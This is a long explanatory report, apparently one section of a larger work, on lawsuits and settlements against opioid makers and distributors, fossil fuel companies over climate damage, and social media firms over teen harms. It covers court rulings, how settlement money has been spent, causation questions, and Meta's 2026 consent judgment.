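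The Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion on the settlement's first day, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Purdue/Sackler $7.4 Billion Opioid Settlement Goes into Effect* (2026). They owe about $500 million in both 2027 and 2028 and $400 million in 2029, which leaves roughly $3.6 billion for the following twelve years. If they pay that remainder in equal installments, the family's whole contribution is worth about $4.7 billion today, discounted at 7 percent a year. A congressional committee estimated the family's net worth at $11 billion in 2021, so the settlement takes a large part of their fortune but probably leaves them very rich. The federal investigation that led Purdue to plead guilty a second time, in 2020, produced no charges against any individual.

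Knoa Pharma has replaced Purdue, and its board has no connection to the old one. Knoa still makes opioids but may not market them, and an independent monitor checks that it limits the risk of its drugs reaching illegal buyers. A foundation with three trustees, including a former White House drug policy director, owns Knoa. The Sacklers may never again sell opioids in the United States, and they and Purdue must publish more than 30 million documents.

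Under the Purdue settlement, individuals can expect at most about $16,000 each, and they have to show that a doctor prescribed them Purdue opioids and that the drugs harmed them. A parent whose son died from pills he got from a friend cannot collect. The other major opioid settlements offer victims even less, since they pay individuals nothing.

### Can selling a lawful drug be a public nuisance?

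Most of the companies settled before the appeals courts had ruled on public nuisance, and the rulings that followed have mostly favored the companies.

In Oklahoma, a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. The money would have funded one year of a plan involving 21 government programs, according to JURIST's *Oklahoma Supreme Court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (2021). The state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment five to one in November 2021, four months after the company had agreed to its $5 billion national settlement. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021) reports that the majority based its decision on the history of the nuisance statute, which had covered local disturbances on land and not the sale of products. The dissenting judge, James Edmondson, thought this reading was too narrow.

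A federal jury found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable to Ohio's Lake and Trumbull counties, and Polster ordered the chains to pay $650.9 million, according to Loveland Magazine's *Opioid judgment against pharmacy chains not allowed under product liability law*. But Ohio's legislature had amended the state's product liability law in 2007, after a city sued gun makers for public nuisance. In December 2024 the state's Supreme Court held that the amended law abolished all public nuisance claims over the sale of products, including the counties'. Justice Melody Stewart dissented in part, according to Court News Ohio, arguing that the law covered only claims for compensation, whereas the counties wanted money to build treatment centers and reduce a continuing harm.

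Maryland's highest court went further in March 2026. In *Express Scripts, Inc. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland* (2026), the county had sued pharmacies and the firms that manage drug benefits for insurers. It argued that English law in the 1660s treated apothecaries who sold products unfit for consumption as a common nuisance. The court held that the licensed dispensing of opioids does not affect a right that the public shares. It added that it would not have expanded nuisance law anyway, because federal and state rules already control opioids at every stage.

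Because of that ruling, Baltimore lost the award it had won against McKesson and AmerisourceBergen. A jury had given the city $266 million in 2024, but the trial judge found the amount excessive. Baltimore City Circuit Court's *MCC Baltimore v. Purdue Pharma L.P. Memo Opinion Abatement* (2025) explains that the verdict held the two distributors responsible for 97 percent of the harm from the city's opioid epidemic, when the evidence supported just under 20 percent at most. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore's $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026) reports that the state's highest court vacated the award, which then totaled $152 million, in April 2026 and sent the case back.

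West Virginia is the main exception. Huntington and Cabell County, where more than one resident in ten was or had been addicted, lost a trial against the three distributors in 2022. According to the law firm Dechert, because the facts were still in dispute, the state's highest court declined to say whether distributing opioids could be a nuisance. So the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, decided the question itself in October 2025. It held that shipping far too many opioids can create a public nuisance, and that abatement can include paying to repair the damage as well as stopping the shipments.

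It did not find the distributors liable. The case went back to the trial court, where the distributors argued in January 2026 that the original findings of fact still stood, according to *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (Mealey's, 2026).

The companies' best argument is that nuisance law has no obvious limit. If a lawful sale can be a nuisance whenever many buyers come to harm, a city could also sue over alcohol or fast cars. This argument is convincing where the seller followed the rules, but less so against a distributor that kept raising its own limits. The Maryland court's confidence in regulation is also hard to reconcile with 16 reports out of 775.

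Local governments that went to trial separately had mixed results. The day after Huntington and Cabell County lost their case in 2022, the distributors settled with the rest of West Virginia's local governments for $400 million. Douglas of West Virginia Public Broadcasting reports that Huntington and Cabell County got no share. Baltimore did better. It stayed out of the national deals and collected about $400 million from other companies, more than half as much as the $747 million that the state of Maryland has secured.

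### After the pills

American doctors wrote about 81 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2012, the peak year. The rate had fallen to about 59 by 2017, when the MDL began, and to about 43 by 2020. More than half of this decline came before the MDL, and all of it before the national settlements. State prescription databases, police action against "pill mills" and warnings to doctors are more likely causes, although fear of lawsuits may have added to the later decline.

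By then, most of the deaths came from other drugs. Heroin deaths began rising steeply around 2010, and illegally made fentanyl spread from about 2013. In 2022, fentanyl and similar synthetic drugs contributed to about 74,000 deaths, compared with about 12,000 for oxycodone and related painkillers.

One cause of the shift was Purdue's decision in August 2010 to change OxyContin so that people could not easily crush the pills to snort or inject them. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began to climb the following month, and grew faster in places where people had previously had more access to heroin and prescription opioids. The economists concluded that each prescription opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula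 (2018) also found larger increases in heroin deaths in states where more people had misused OxyContin.

These studies do not show that Purdue was blameless. Purdue marketed OxyContin less in states that required special prescription forms in 1996. Alpert, Powell, Evans and Lieber (2022) found that overdose deaths grew more slowly in those states than in the rest of the country over the next two decades. This supports the governments' claim that the original marketing led to later deaths from illegal drugs. But it also means that limits on selling pills, which would have been very useful in 2000, could do little for someone using fentanyl in 2022.

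The distributors' new limits have also caused problems for people in pain. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that pharmacies had trouble getting opioids and other controlled drugs, such as Adderall and Xanax, for patients with valid prescriptions. Research on dose reductions, most of them made before the settlements, suggests that cutting a patient's supply can be dangerous. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) followed about 114,000 American patients on stable, high doses of opioids. Those whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or similar emergencies per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 for the others. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already in trouble, which would explain some of the gap.

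### Where the money has gone

The opioid settlements have stricter spending rules than the tobacco settlement, which let states use the money for anything. KFF Health News describes the rules as an attempt to avoid repeating that experience. At least 85 percent of the money from the distributors and Johnson & Johnson has to go toward the opioid epidemic. The agreements list suitable uses, such as treatment and naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, but the list is long and flexible. The national agreements require governments to report publicly only the money they spend on purposes other than the epidemic, so reporting on the rest depends largely on state law.

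A team from KFF Health News, Johns Hopkins University and the nonprofit Shatterproof has collected the available records. *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026) reports that state and local governments spent or committed about $3.7 billion of settlement money in 2025, on more than 17,500 uses. About 9 percent went to housing, including $58.6 million for a Connecticut program that gives people with addictions a rental voucher and a case manager. In 2024 the total was nearly $2.7 billion, including $615 million for treatment, $279 million for overdose reversal drugs and about $61 million for law enforcement. The team could not trace about 20 percent of the 2024 money because governments disclosed too little. In 2022 and 2023 the untraceable share was about a third, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash*.

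Some purchases had little to do with addiction. *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026) lists $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey; $130,000 for surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana; and, in West Virginia, $84,000 for ordinary city expenses in Mullens and $36,200 for a pickleball court elsewhere in the state. *Opioid settlement spending shows need for more oversight, NJ advocates warn* (DiFilippo, 2026) notes that New Jersey's reports also include concerts, bounce houses and gym equipment for police. Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20 percent of its settlement money, and *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) traces millions of dollars of it to police gear and technology.

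The four purchases from Camden to the pickleball court total about $400,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the year's spending. Substitution could be a much bigger problem. If a city pays for an existing service with settlement money and spends the savings elsewhere, the purchase looks suitable in its records, but nobody gets any extra help. New Brunswick, New Jersey, described $520,000 for homeless services partly as "budgetary offsets". *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a dispute over the same practice in Washington, D.C.'s 2027 budget.

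Other governments have hardly started spending their settlement money. Wisconsin's local governments have received more than $160 million, but only eight had spent over half their share by the end of 2025, and 16 had spent nothing, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). Saving some of the money is reasonable because the payments will eventually stop, but saved money doesn't help people at risk of an overdose now.

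### Has the money reduced deaths?

US overdose deaths from all drugs fell from about 105,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024. The Michigan Attorney General reports a 34 percent drop in that state and partly credits the settlements, but cites no study. CBS News reports that, as of a December count, Michigan's local governments had spent only $38 million of the $214 million they had received, so their share of the money can't explain much of the decline. The state government spends a separate share.

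Overdose deaths also fell in Canada, which had no comparable settlement money. Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2026 that a disruption in the fentanyl supply probably explains much of the decline in both countries. Settlement money may still have saved lives, most plausibly by paying for naloxone, because it works within minutes and treatment programs take years to build. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare places that spent the money early with similar places that saved it, but gaps in the spending records make that difficult.

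## Can courts make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage?

Opioid distributors kept records of the pills they sent to each pharmacy, so Huntington could show what each company had shipped into its county. No town can do the same with carbon dioxide, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere. The warming that dries out a forest in Colorado comes from fuel that people around the world have burned for more than a century.

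Each emitter's share is also small, like each driver's share of the exhaust from the busy road. If a company is responsible for 2 percent of emissions, almost all of the damage would have happened without it. Courts could make each company pay in proportion to its emissions, much as California did with the makers of DES, but few courts have adopted that rule.

It is not obvious whether to attribute fossil fuel emissions to the companies or to their customers. An oil company emits some carbon dioxide when it drills and refines, but its customers, including the towns that sue, emit far more when they burn the fuel. Most of the burning also happens outside the state or country whose court hears the case.

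Climate science solves part of the problem. Researchers compare the chance of a heat wave today with its chance in a modeled world without human emissions. If emissions made the heat wave three times as likely, the formula for the probability of causation gives 67 percent. Researchers can then rerun the models without one company's emissions. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin used this method to link 111 large producers to $28 trillion in economic losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. They attributed emissions from fuel that customers burned to the producer, and courts cannot use climate models to decide whether that is fair.

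### From emissions to deception

Early American suits were about the emissions themselves. In 2004 a group of states and New York City asked a federal court to order five power companies to cut their carbon dioxide emissions, which came to 650 million tons a year, or about 2.5 percent of the world total. The plaintiffs relied on federal common law, meaning rules that federal judges develop, which had long covered pollution that crosses state lines. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced those rules, because Congress had given EPA the job of regulating emissions.

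Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people, sued two dozen energy companies for money instead. Sea ice had protected the village from winter storms, and as the ice retreated, the village faced relocation costs of up to $400 million. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Clean Air Act had displaced claims for damages too.

The Supreme Court had left open whether people could sue under state law, and in 2017 cities and counties began doing so. Journalists had by then published documents showing that Exxon's own scientists studied global warming in the 1970s and 1980s, so the new suits made a new accusation, that the companies had misled the public, as the states had alleged against cigarette makers. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran et al., 2023) later found that between 63 and 83 percent of the company's projections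 had been accurate, while in public the company stressed how uncertain the science was.

Deceiving the public is easier to condemn than selling a lawful fuel, but it adds a step to proving causation. Suppose a company sold 3 percent of the fuel behind the warming, and a tenth of those sales depended on the public not knowing the danger. The deception then accounts for 0.3 percent of the damage, or $3 million of a $1 billion wildfire bill. The share of sales that depended on deception is very hard to estimate, because most people kept driving after they had heard about climate change.

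### Boulder's lawsuit

The city of Boulder, Colorado, and Boulder County sued ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor on April 17, 2018. The Colorado Supreme Court's *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025) lists claims for nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and conspiracy. The trespass claim treats floodwater, fire and hail as invasions of the city's and county's land. The two governments want the companies to share the cost of fighting wildfires, rebuilding drains, coping with drought and repairing public buildings. They do not ask the court to stop sales or limit emissions.

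The parties spent the first five years arguing about which court should hear the case. The companies moved it to federal court, and the federal judges sent it back to state court. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, in April 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, as the Biden administration had advised.

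In June 2024 Judge Robert Gunning let most of the claims go ahead. He noted that if the companies were right about federal law, the local governments would be left "without legal recourse" (Denver Gazette, 2025). He also held that the deadline for suing over nuisance and trespass had not passed, because the alleged wrong was continuing. He dismissed a consumer protection claim but allowed Boulder to file a more detailed version.

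Colorado's Supreme Court agreed with him 5–2 in May 2025. The majority reasoned that the old federal common law no longer existed and so could not override state law. It also found no conflict with the Clean Air Act, because Boulder wanted damages from companies that produce and sell fuel, not limits on emitters. The dissenting justices thought that Boulder needed Congress's permission to sue over emissions from other states, and that emissions from abroad were a matter for US foreign policy.

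### The argument before eight justices

The US Supreme Court took *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) in February 2026. The companies had asked whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries from the climate effects of interstate and international emissions. The justices added the question of whether they had jurisdiction to hear the case at this stage. Eight justices heard the argument on October 5, 2026, because Justice Samuel Alito had withdrawn a week earlier without giving a reason.

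Kannon Shanmugam, the companies' lawyer, argued that the Constitution's structure makes pollution across state lines a federal matter. Otherwise, he warned, some 90,000 municipalities could make national energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages (ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers*, 2026). Suncor had written in its petition that "Boulder, Colorado, cannot make energy policy for the entire country" (Courthouse News' *Supreme Court takes up fossil fuel giants’ bid*).

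The companies have a narrower argument that seems stronger. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), landowners in Vermont sued a New York paper mill that was polluting Lake Champlain. The Supreme Court held that they could not use Vermont's nuisance law, because the mill would then have had to comply with the law of every state its waste reached. The companies argue that Colorado, by analogy, should not apply its law to fuel burned in Texas or Germany. Colorado produces only about 0.2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, so nearly all the warming Boulder complains of comes from emissions elsewhere.

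Legal Planet's *Guide to Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, by UCLA law professors who mostly favor Boulder's side, replies that the Court deliberately left the Vermont landowners a remedy under New York law, while the oil companies' position would leave Boulder with none. The guide also relies on *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Court upheld a state's power to award punitive damages against a nuclear company even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. It argues that the Clean Air Act should likewise allow state damages, especially since it has clauses that preserve other legal rights.

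Kevin Russell, arguing for Boulder, compared the case to someone in New York defaming a Boulder resident on national television, or someone in California releasing a computer virus that does damage in Colorado. He told the justices that nobody thinks only federal law can provide a remedy in those situations. He also said the case was about deception, not emissions.

Boulder accuses fossil fuel companies of deception, but the alleged deception harmed Boulder only by leading people to burn more fuel. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that Justice Elena Kagan, who seemed sympathetic to Boulder, suggested at one point that its theory of injury depended on excessive emissions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said Boulder was running into a "wall of precedents" that made interstate air and water pollution a federal matter.

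The companies had trouble distinguishing the case from the tobacco and opioid suits. Kagan asked whether, if this was the third chapter of the same story, those suits had been preempted too. Shanmugam answered that climate was "a very different book". He said the earlier suits were more specific about the harm and did not involve air or water pollution. The distinction has some merit, because a smoker falls ill from cigarettes she bought and smoked, while a house in Boulder may burn because of fuel from anywhere. But Chief Justice John Roberts was also unsure what set the case apart from others the Court had let state courts hear, according to Sanders (2026), *The Supreme Court justices weren’t buying some of Big Oil’s arguments*, published by an advocacy group that supports the suits.

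Roberts also worried about a Boulder win, saying that a municipality in every state would file a copy of its complaint the next day. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Russell faced many questions about where such claims would end. Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* says the justices feared nearly limitless litigation.

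The Trump administration argued alongside the companies that greenhouse gases are for Congress and EPA to regulate. But in February 2026 EPA had rescinded its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, and disclaimed authority to regulate them under the Clean Air Act. Justice Neil Gorsuch wondered whether this meant that "nobody can sue at all". Sarah Harris, for the government, answered that Congress had dealt with the issue in other ways, such as renewable fuel standards, and that states could not fill a federal gap with their own law. Under her position, the companies would have no emissions rule to follow and no damages to pay. Shavell's theory implies that even weak liability is worth having in that situation.

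### What each ruling would do

The Court may decide the case without ruling on any of this, because federal law generally lets it review only final judgments from state courts. Boulder's case has not even reached the exchange of evidence. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson, Sonia Sotomayor and Clarence Thomas all raised the issue. When asked how the companies had been injured so far, Shanmugam could cite only their legal bills.

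Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, counts more than two dozen similar claims, and others count several dozen. None of them has reached trial, according to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*. The main possibilities are these:

| Ruling | Boulder's case | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
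| The Court has no jurisdiction | Returns to Colorado's courts | Continue, with the federal question open |
| A 4–4 tie | Continues under Colorado's ruling | Continue, with no national precedent |
| Federal law does not bar the claims | Moves on to the exchange of evidence | Defendants lose their main defense |
| Colorado's law cannot reach emissions in other states | Claims about deception inside Colorado survive | Plaintiffs probably have to narrow their claims too |
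| Federal law bars all such claims | Ends | Most end |

Boulder needs only four votes, since a tie leaves Colorado's decision in place. But neither a tie nor a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction would give other plaintiffs much security. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* notes that such a dismissal would leave the disagreement among lower courts unresolved. A federal appeals court dismissed New York City's suit in 2021, while Hawaii's Supreme Court let Honolulu's proceed in 2023.

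If the Court limits Colorado law to deception within the state, Boulder would keep a case but probably lose most of its damages. It would have to show how much of its wildfire costs resulted from what people in Colorado read and heard. States that want penalties for misleading advertising would lose less, because they do not have to connect the advertising to a fire. The newest suits use a wider range of claims. *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*, a list by the advocacy group Center for Climate Integrity, includes an antitrust case that Michigan brought against BP and others, and a wrongful death claim by the estate of a Washington woman, Juliana Leon.

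Legal Planet warns that the reasoning in a broad ruling for the companies might extend beyond climate law to other harms that spread across state lines. A company whose product does a little damage in every state could then argue that no single state's courts may make it pay.

The Climate Litigation Database listed no decision as of November 12, 2026, and the Court will probably rule by the end of June 2027. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to shield oil companies from such suits.

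### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

A German court has gone further than any American court in examining a company's share of climate damage. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as a glacier has melted. If ice or rock falls into the lake, the city could flood. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company with no operations in Peru.

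Lliuya claimed that RWE had contributed to melting the glacier. By one estimate, the company had produced 0.47 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution, so he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting Huaraz from the lake, about €17,000. He relied on a section of the German civil code, normally used against neighbors, that lets owners demand an end to interference with their property.

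A lower court dismissed the claim in 2016 because too many emitters had contributed for RWE's part to count as a cause. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed and ordered expert evidence. Its judges and experts visited Huaraz in 2022. On May 28, 2025, the court ruled against Lliuya on the facts, finding that the flood risk to his house was not serious enough. The experts had put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1 percent, and said that even then the water would be too shallow and slow to threaten the building. Lliuya's side objected that the estimate took too little account of thawing permafrost, which can loosen the slopes above the lake.

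RWE won, but the court rejected most of its legal defenses. The judges held that a large emitter can, in principle, be required to pay for protection against climate damage in proportion to its share of emissions. Neither the distance between Germany and Peru, the number of other emitters, nor the permits for RWE's power stations ruled this out. The court also accepted that a property owner can sue before the damage happens if the threat is serious enough.

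This approach avoids the question of whether RWE's emissions made the difference, which no single emitter's could. It also keeps liability in proportion to emissions, so a 0.47 percent share of $1 trillion in damage would be $4.7 billion. But Lliuya spent ten years in court over €17,000, and he would have needed hundreds of similar suits to cover the whole cost. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a plaintiff with a more exposed house would have to start again. Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have brought a similar claim in Switzerland against the cement maker Holcim for 0.42 percent of their losses.

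### Cutting emissions by court order

The Dutch campaign group Milieudefensie sued Shell for a change in conduct instead of money. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its net emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single oil company must cut them. It also doubted that the order would help, because if Shell stopped selling some of its fuel, other companies could sell it instead. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

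Substitution is a serious objection to suing one company at a time. It is a weaker objection to damages that every large producer has to pay, because competitors would then face similar costs.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded in an advisory opinion that international law requires states to protect the climate. Failing to do so, for example by subsidizing fossil fuels or licensing new exploration, may be a wrongful act. A state could then owe reparation, but only if the causal link between the wrongful act and the damage is sufficiently direct and certain. The opinion is not binding and does not make companies liable, although the court held that governments must regulate them.

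### Sending the bill by statute

Vermont and New York have tried to avoid the problem of proof by changing the law. Vermont's 2024 statute lets the state calculate what greenhouse gas emissions since 1995 have cost it and divide the bill among large fossil fuel producers. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2024, with a fixed total of $75 billion over 25 years. Both apply to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions in the years they cover, including emissions from the fuel they sold:

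payment = total bill × (company's emissions / all covered companies' emissions)

A company with 4 percent of the covered emissions would owe New York $3 billion, or $120 million a year if it spread the payments evenly. The state does not have to prove that the company was careless or misled anyone. This approach is modeled on the federal Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste they may have dumped legally decades earlier.

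These laws raise money for flood defenses and similar projects, but they do little to reduce emissions directly. The charge depends on past sales, so a company cannot lower it by selling less oil now. For the same reason, the charge should not raise gasoline prices much, which supporters present as an advantage. The tobacco settlement, by contrast, discouraged smoking by collecting money on each new pack. A charge for past emissions affects companies' future behavior mainly if they expect another charge later.

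Business groups sued to block Vermont's law in December 2024, and 22 states led by West Virginia challenged New York's in early 2025. The US Justice Department sued both states that May. The challengers argue that the laws punish companies for conduct outside the state and interfere in a federal matter, much like the companies' argument in Suncor. No court had ruled on whether either law was valid by the end of 2025. If the Supreme Court accepts the companies' constitutional theory, both laws will probably be hard to defend. A ruling based only on jurisdiction would not help either side much.

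### Investors, investment and emissions

Share prices give some indication of whether investors take climate suits seriously. Misato Sato and colleagues, in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2024), examined 108 climate lawsuits against 98 companies listed in the United States and Europe between 2005 and 2021. They used an event study, which estimates how a share normally moves with the market and treats the remaining movement around a filing or ruling as the effect of the news:

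abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

A new lawsuit or an unfavorable ruling reduced a company's value by 0.41 percent on average. The largest fossil fuel and cement producers lost 0.57 percent of their value after a filing and 1.5 percent after an unfavorable judgment.

For a company worth $500 billion, a 0.57 percent fall in value is $2.85 billion, much more than it would spend on lawyers. If losing the suit would cost it $100 billion, that fall would mean investors thought a loss was about 3 percentage points more likely than before. But large oil companies' shares often move that much on an ordinary day, so the result depends on averaging many events. Unfavorable judgments were also rare, which makes the 1.5 percent figure less certain. Investors may have expected some suits, in which case the study would understate their effect.

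A lower share price gives managers a reason to avoid the next suit, but it is not evidence that they have changed what the company produces. Shell is the best test case because it was under a court order for more than three years. Five months after the 2021 judgment, it set a target of halving emissions from its own operations by 2030, which make up roughly 5 percent of its total once emissions from customers' fuel are included. In March 2024, with the order still in force, Shell weakened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells from a 20 percent cut to a cut of 15–20 percent, and dropped its 2035 target.

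BP, which faced no such order, also retreated. In February 2025 it raised planned spending on oil and gas to $10 billion a year and cut planned investment in low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year. Shareholder pressure and the high oil and gas prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably influenced both companies more than the courts did.

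## Have lawsuits changed how social media is designed?

Lawsuits have changed Facebook and Instagram more than they have changed any oil company. In August 2026 Meta, which owns both apps, settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion and agreed to limit how long and how late American teenagers can use the apps. The states had begun suing less than three years earlier. It is unclear whether the changes will make teenagers healthier, or do much good if TikTok and YouTube don't make them too.

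### Suing over design instead of content

For years, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stopped most suits of this kind. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The victim of a libelous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if someone posts the letter on Facebook, the victim can sue only the author. A girl who developed an eating disorder after watching dieting videos on Instagram therefore had no claim against Instagram over the videos.

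In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), two families overcame this obstacle. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. The Ninth Circuit let the families sue because their claim concerned the company's own design. Snap could have removed the filter without altering anything its users had posted.

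Other families and hundreds of school districts took the same approach against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, as have plaintiffs in recent suits over AI chatbots. The families and districts sued over features such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, a feed that never ends. But design and content are hard to separate in these cases, because an endless feed holds a teenager's attention only if she likes what is in it.

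The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, as a multidistrict litigation in October 2022. A year later she ruled on the platforms' features one at a time. Families could sue over weak age checks and the difficulty of deleting an account, because the companies could fix those without publishing less. They could not sue over the endless feed or the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, because fixing those would mean showing users fewer posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees similar cases in California's state courts, took a broader view of what counts as design.

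The states also sued over Meta's own public statements, which Section 230 does not protect. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research, including a slide on which Meta's researchers wrote that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this was a third of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies. The states alleged that Meta had meanwhile assured parents that its apps were safe.

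### Two verdicts in two days

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, after state investigators set up a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl that soon received sexual messages. On March 24, 2026, a jury found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The state had asked for $2 billion, according to a Reason article critical of the case (2026).

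The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The trial judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Unlike New Mexico, she had to prove that the apps had injured her herself. California law made this easier because a plaintiff there only has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in her injury, even if there were other causes.

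Thousands of similar claims are pending. If 3,000 of them ended in awards of $6 million, the total would be $18 billion, so the companies have good reason to avoid a second verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial either settled or dropped their claims. In late October, jury selection began in a case brought by two others. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, and Meta had settled with one and settled with the other that week. Snap settled with both on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), and the trial ended before the court had finished choosing a jury.

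School districts have had a similar experience. Breathitt County's schools in Kentucky were due to go to trial first in federal court, in June 2026, but settled with all four companies beforehand. The next trial is scheduled for February 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). A bellwether case that settles privately gives little indication of what the remaining cases are worth.

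Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the New Mexico case, on public nuisance, without a jury. In August 2026 he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million in abatement for treatment and prevention programs. He compared the company's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The comparison matters because factory smoke is a traditional nuisance, whereas several courts have held that selling opioids was not one.

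Biedscheid also limited New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and required warnings on the apps. These measures last five years, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. But he declined to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, because that might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Meta says it will appeal.

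In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about their privacy and its handling of hate speech. The case was not about teenagers. Meta plans to appeal that order as well. If the order stands, Meta will pay more in one state's deception case than in its settlement with 47 states.

### What Meta agreed to

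California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland in mid-August 2026, and other states were due to follow. On August 25 their lawyers showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide deck he had helped write about how the company responded to regulation. One slide contained the sentence "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He testified that he did not remember writing it. Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri, had just begun testifying, and the states expected to call Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

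The two sides settled overnight. Gonzalez Rogers received the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) at 6 a.m. on August 26 and entered the judgment later that day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The District of Columbia and three territories also signed, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). New Mexico already had its own judgment, and Florida's attorney general stayed out because he thought the terms were too weak.

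Meta will pay the states $1.2 billion a year for ten years, or $12 billion, and up to about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar rules. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the guaranteed payments are worth about $8.4 billion today if the first is due in a year. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that even the full amount is only about three months' profit for Meta.

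Unlike the tobacco companies' payments, these guaranteed sums don't depend on how much people use the product. Meta owes the same $1.2 billion however long teenagers spend scrolling. Any benefit to teenagers must therefore come from the conduct terms or from what the states do with the money.

The main conduct terms apply to users aged 13 to 17. They can spend up to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and they cannot use either app between midnight and 6 a.m. They get no notifications during school hours and do not see how many likes a post has. These are default settings that only a parent can change. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also lists prompts to take a break, a chronological feed for teenagers who ask for it, and a ban on certain filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

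These limits don't protect a 14-year-old whose profile lists her age as 21. Meta must therefore be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy within a year, and outside testers will check its system annually.

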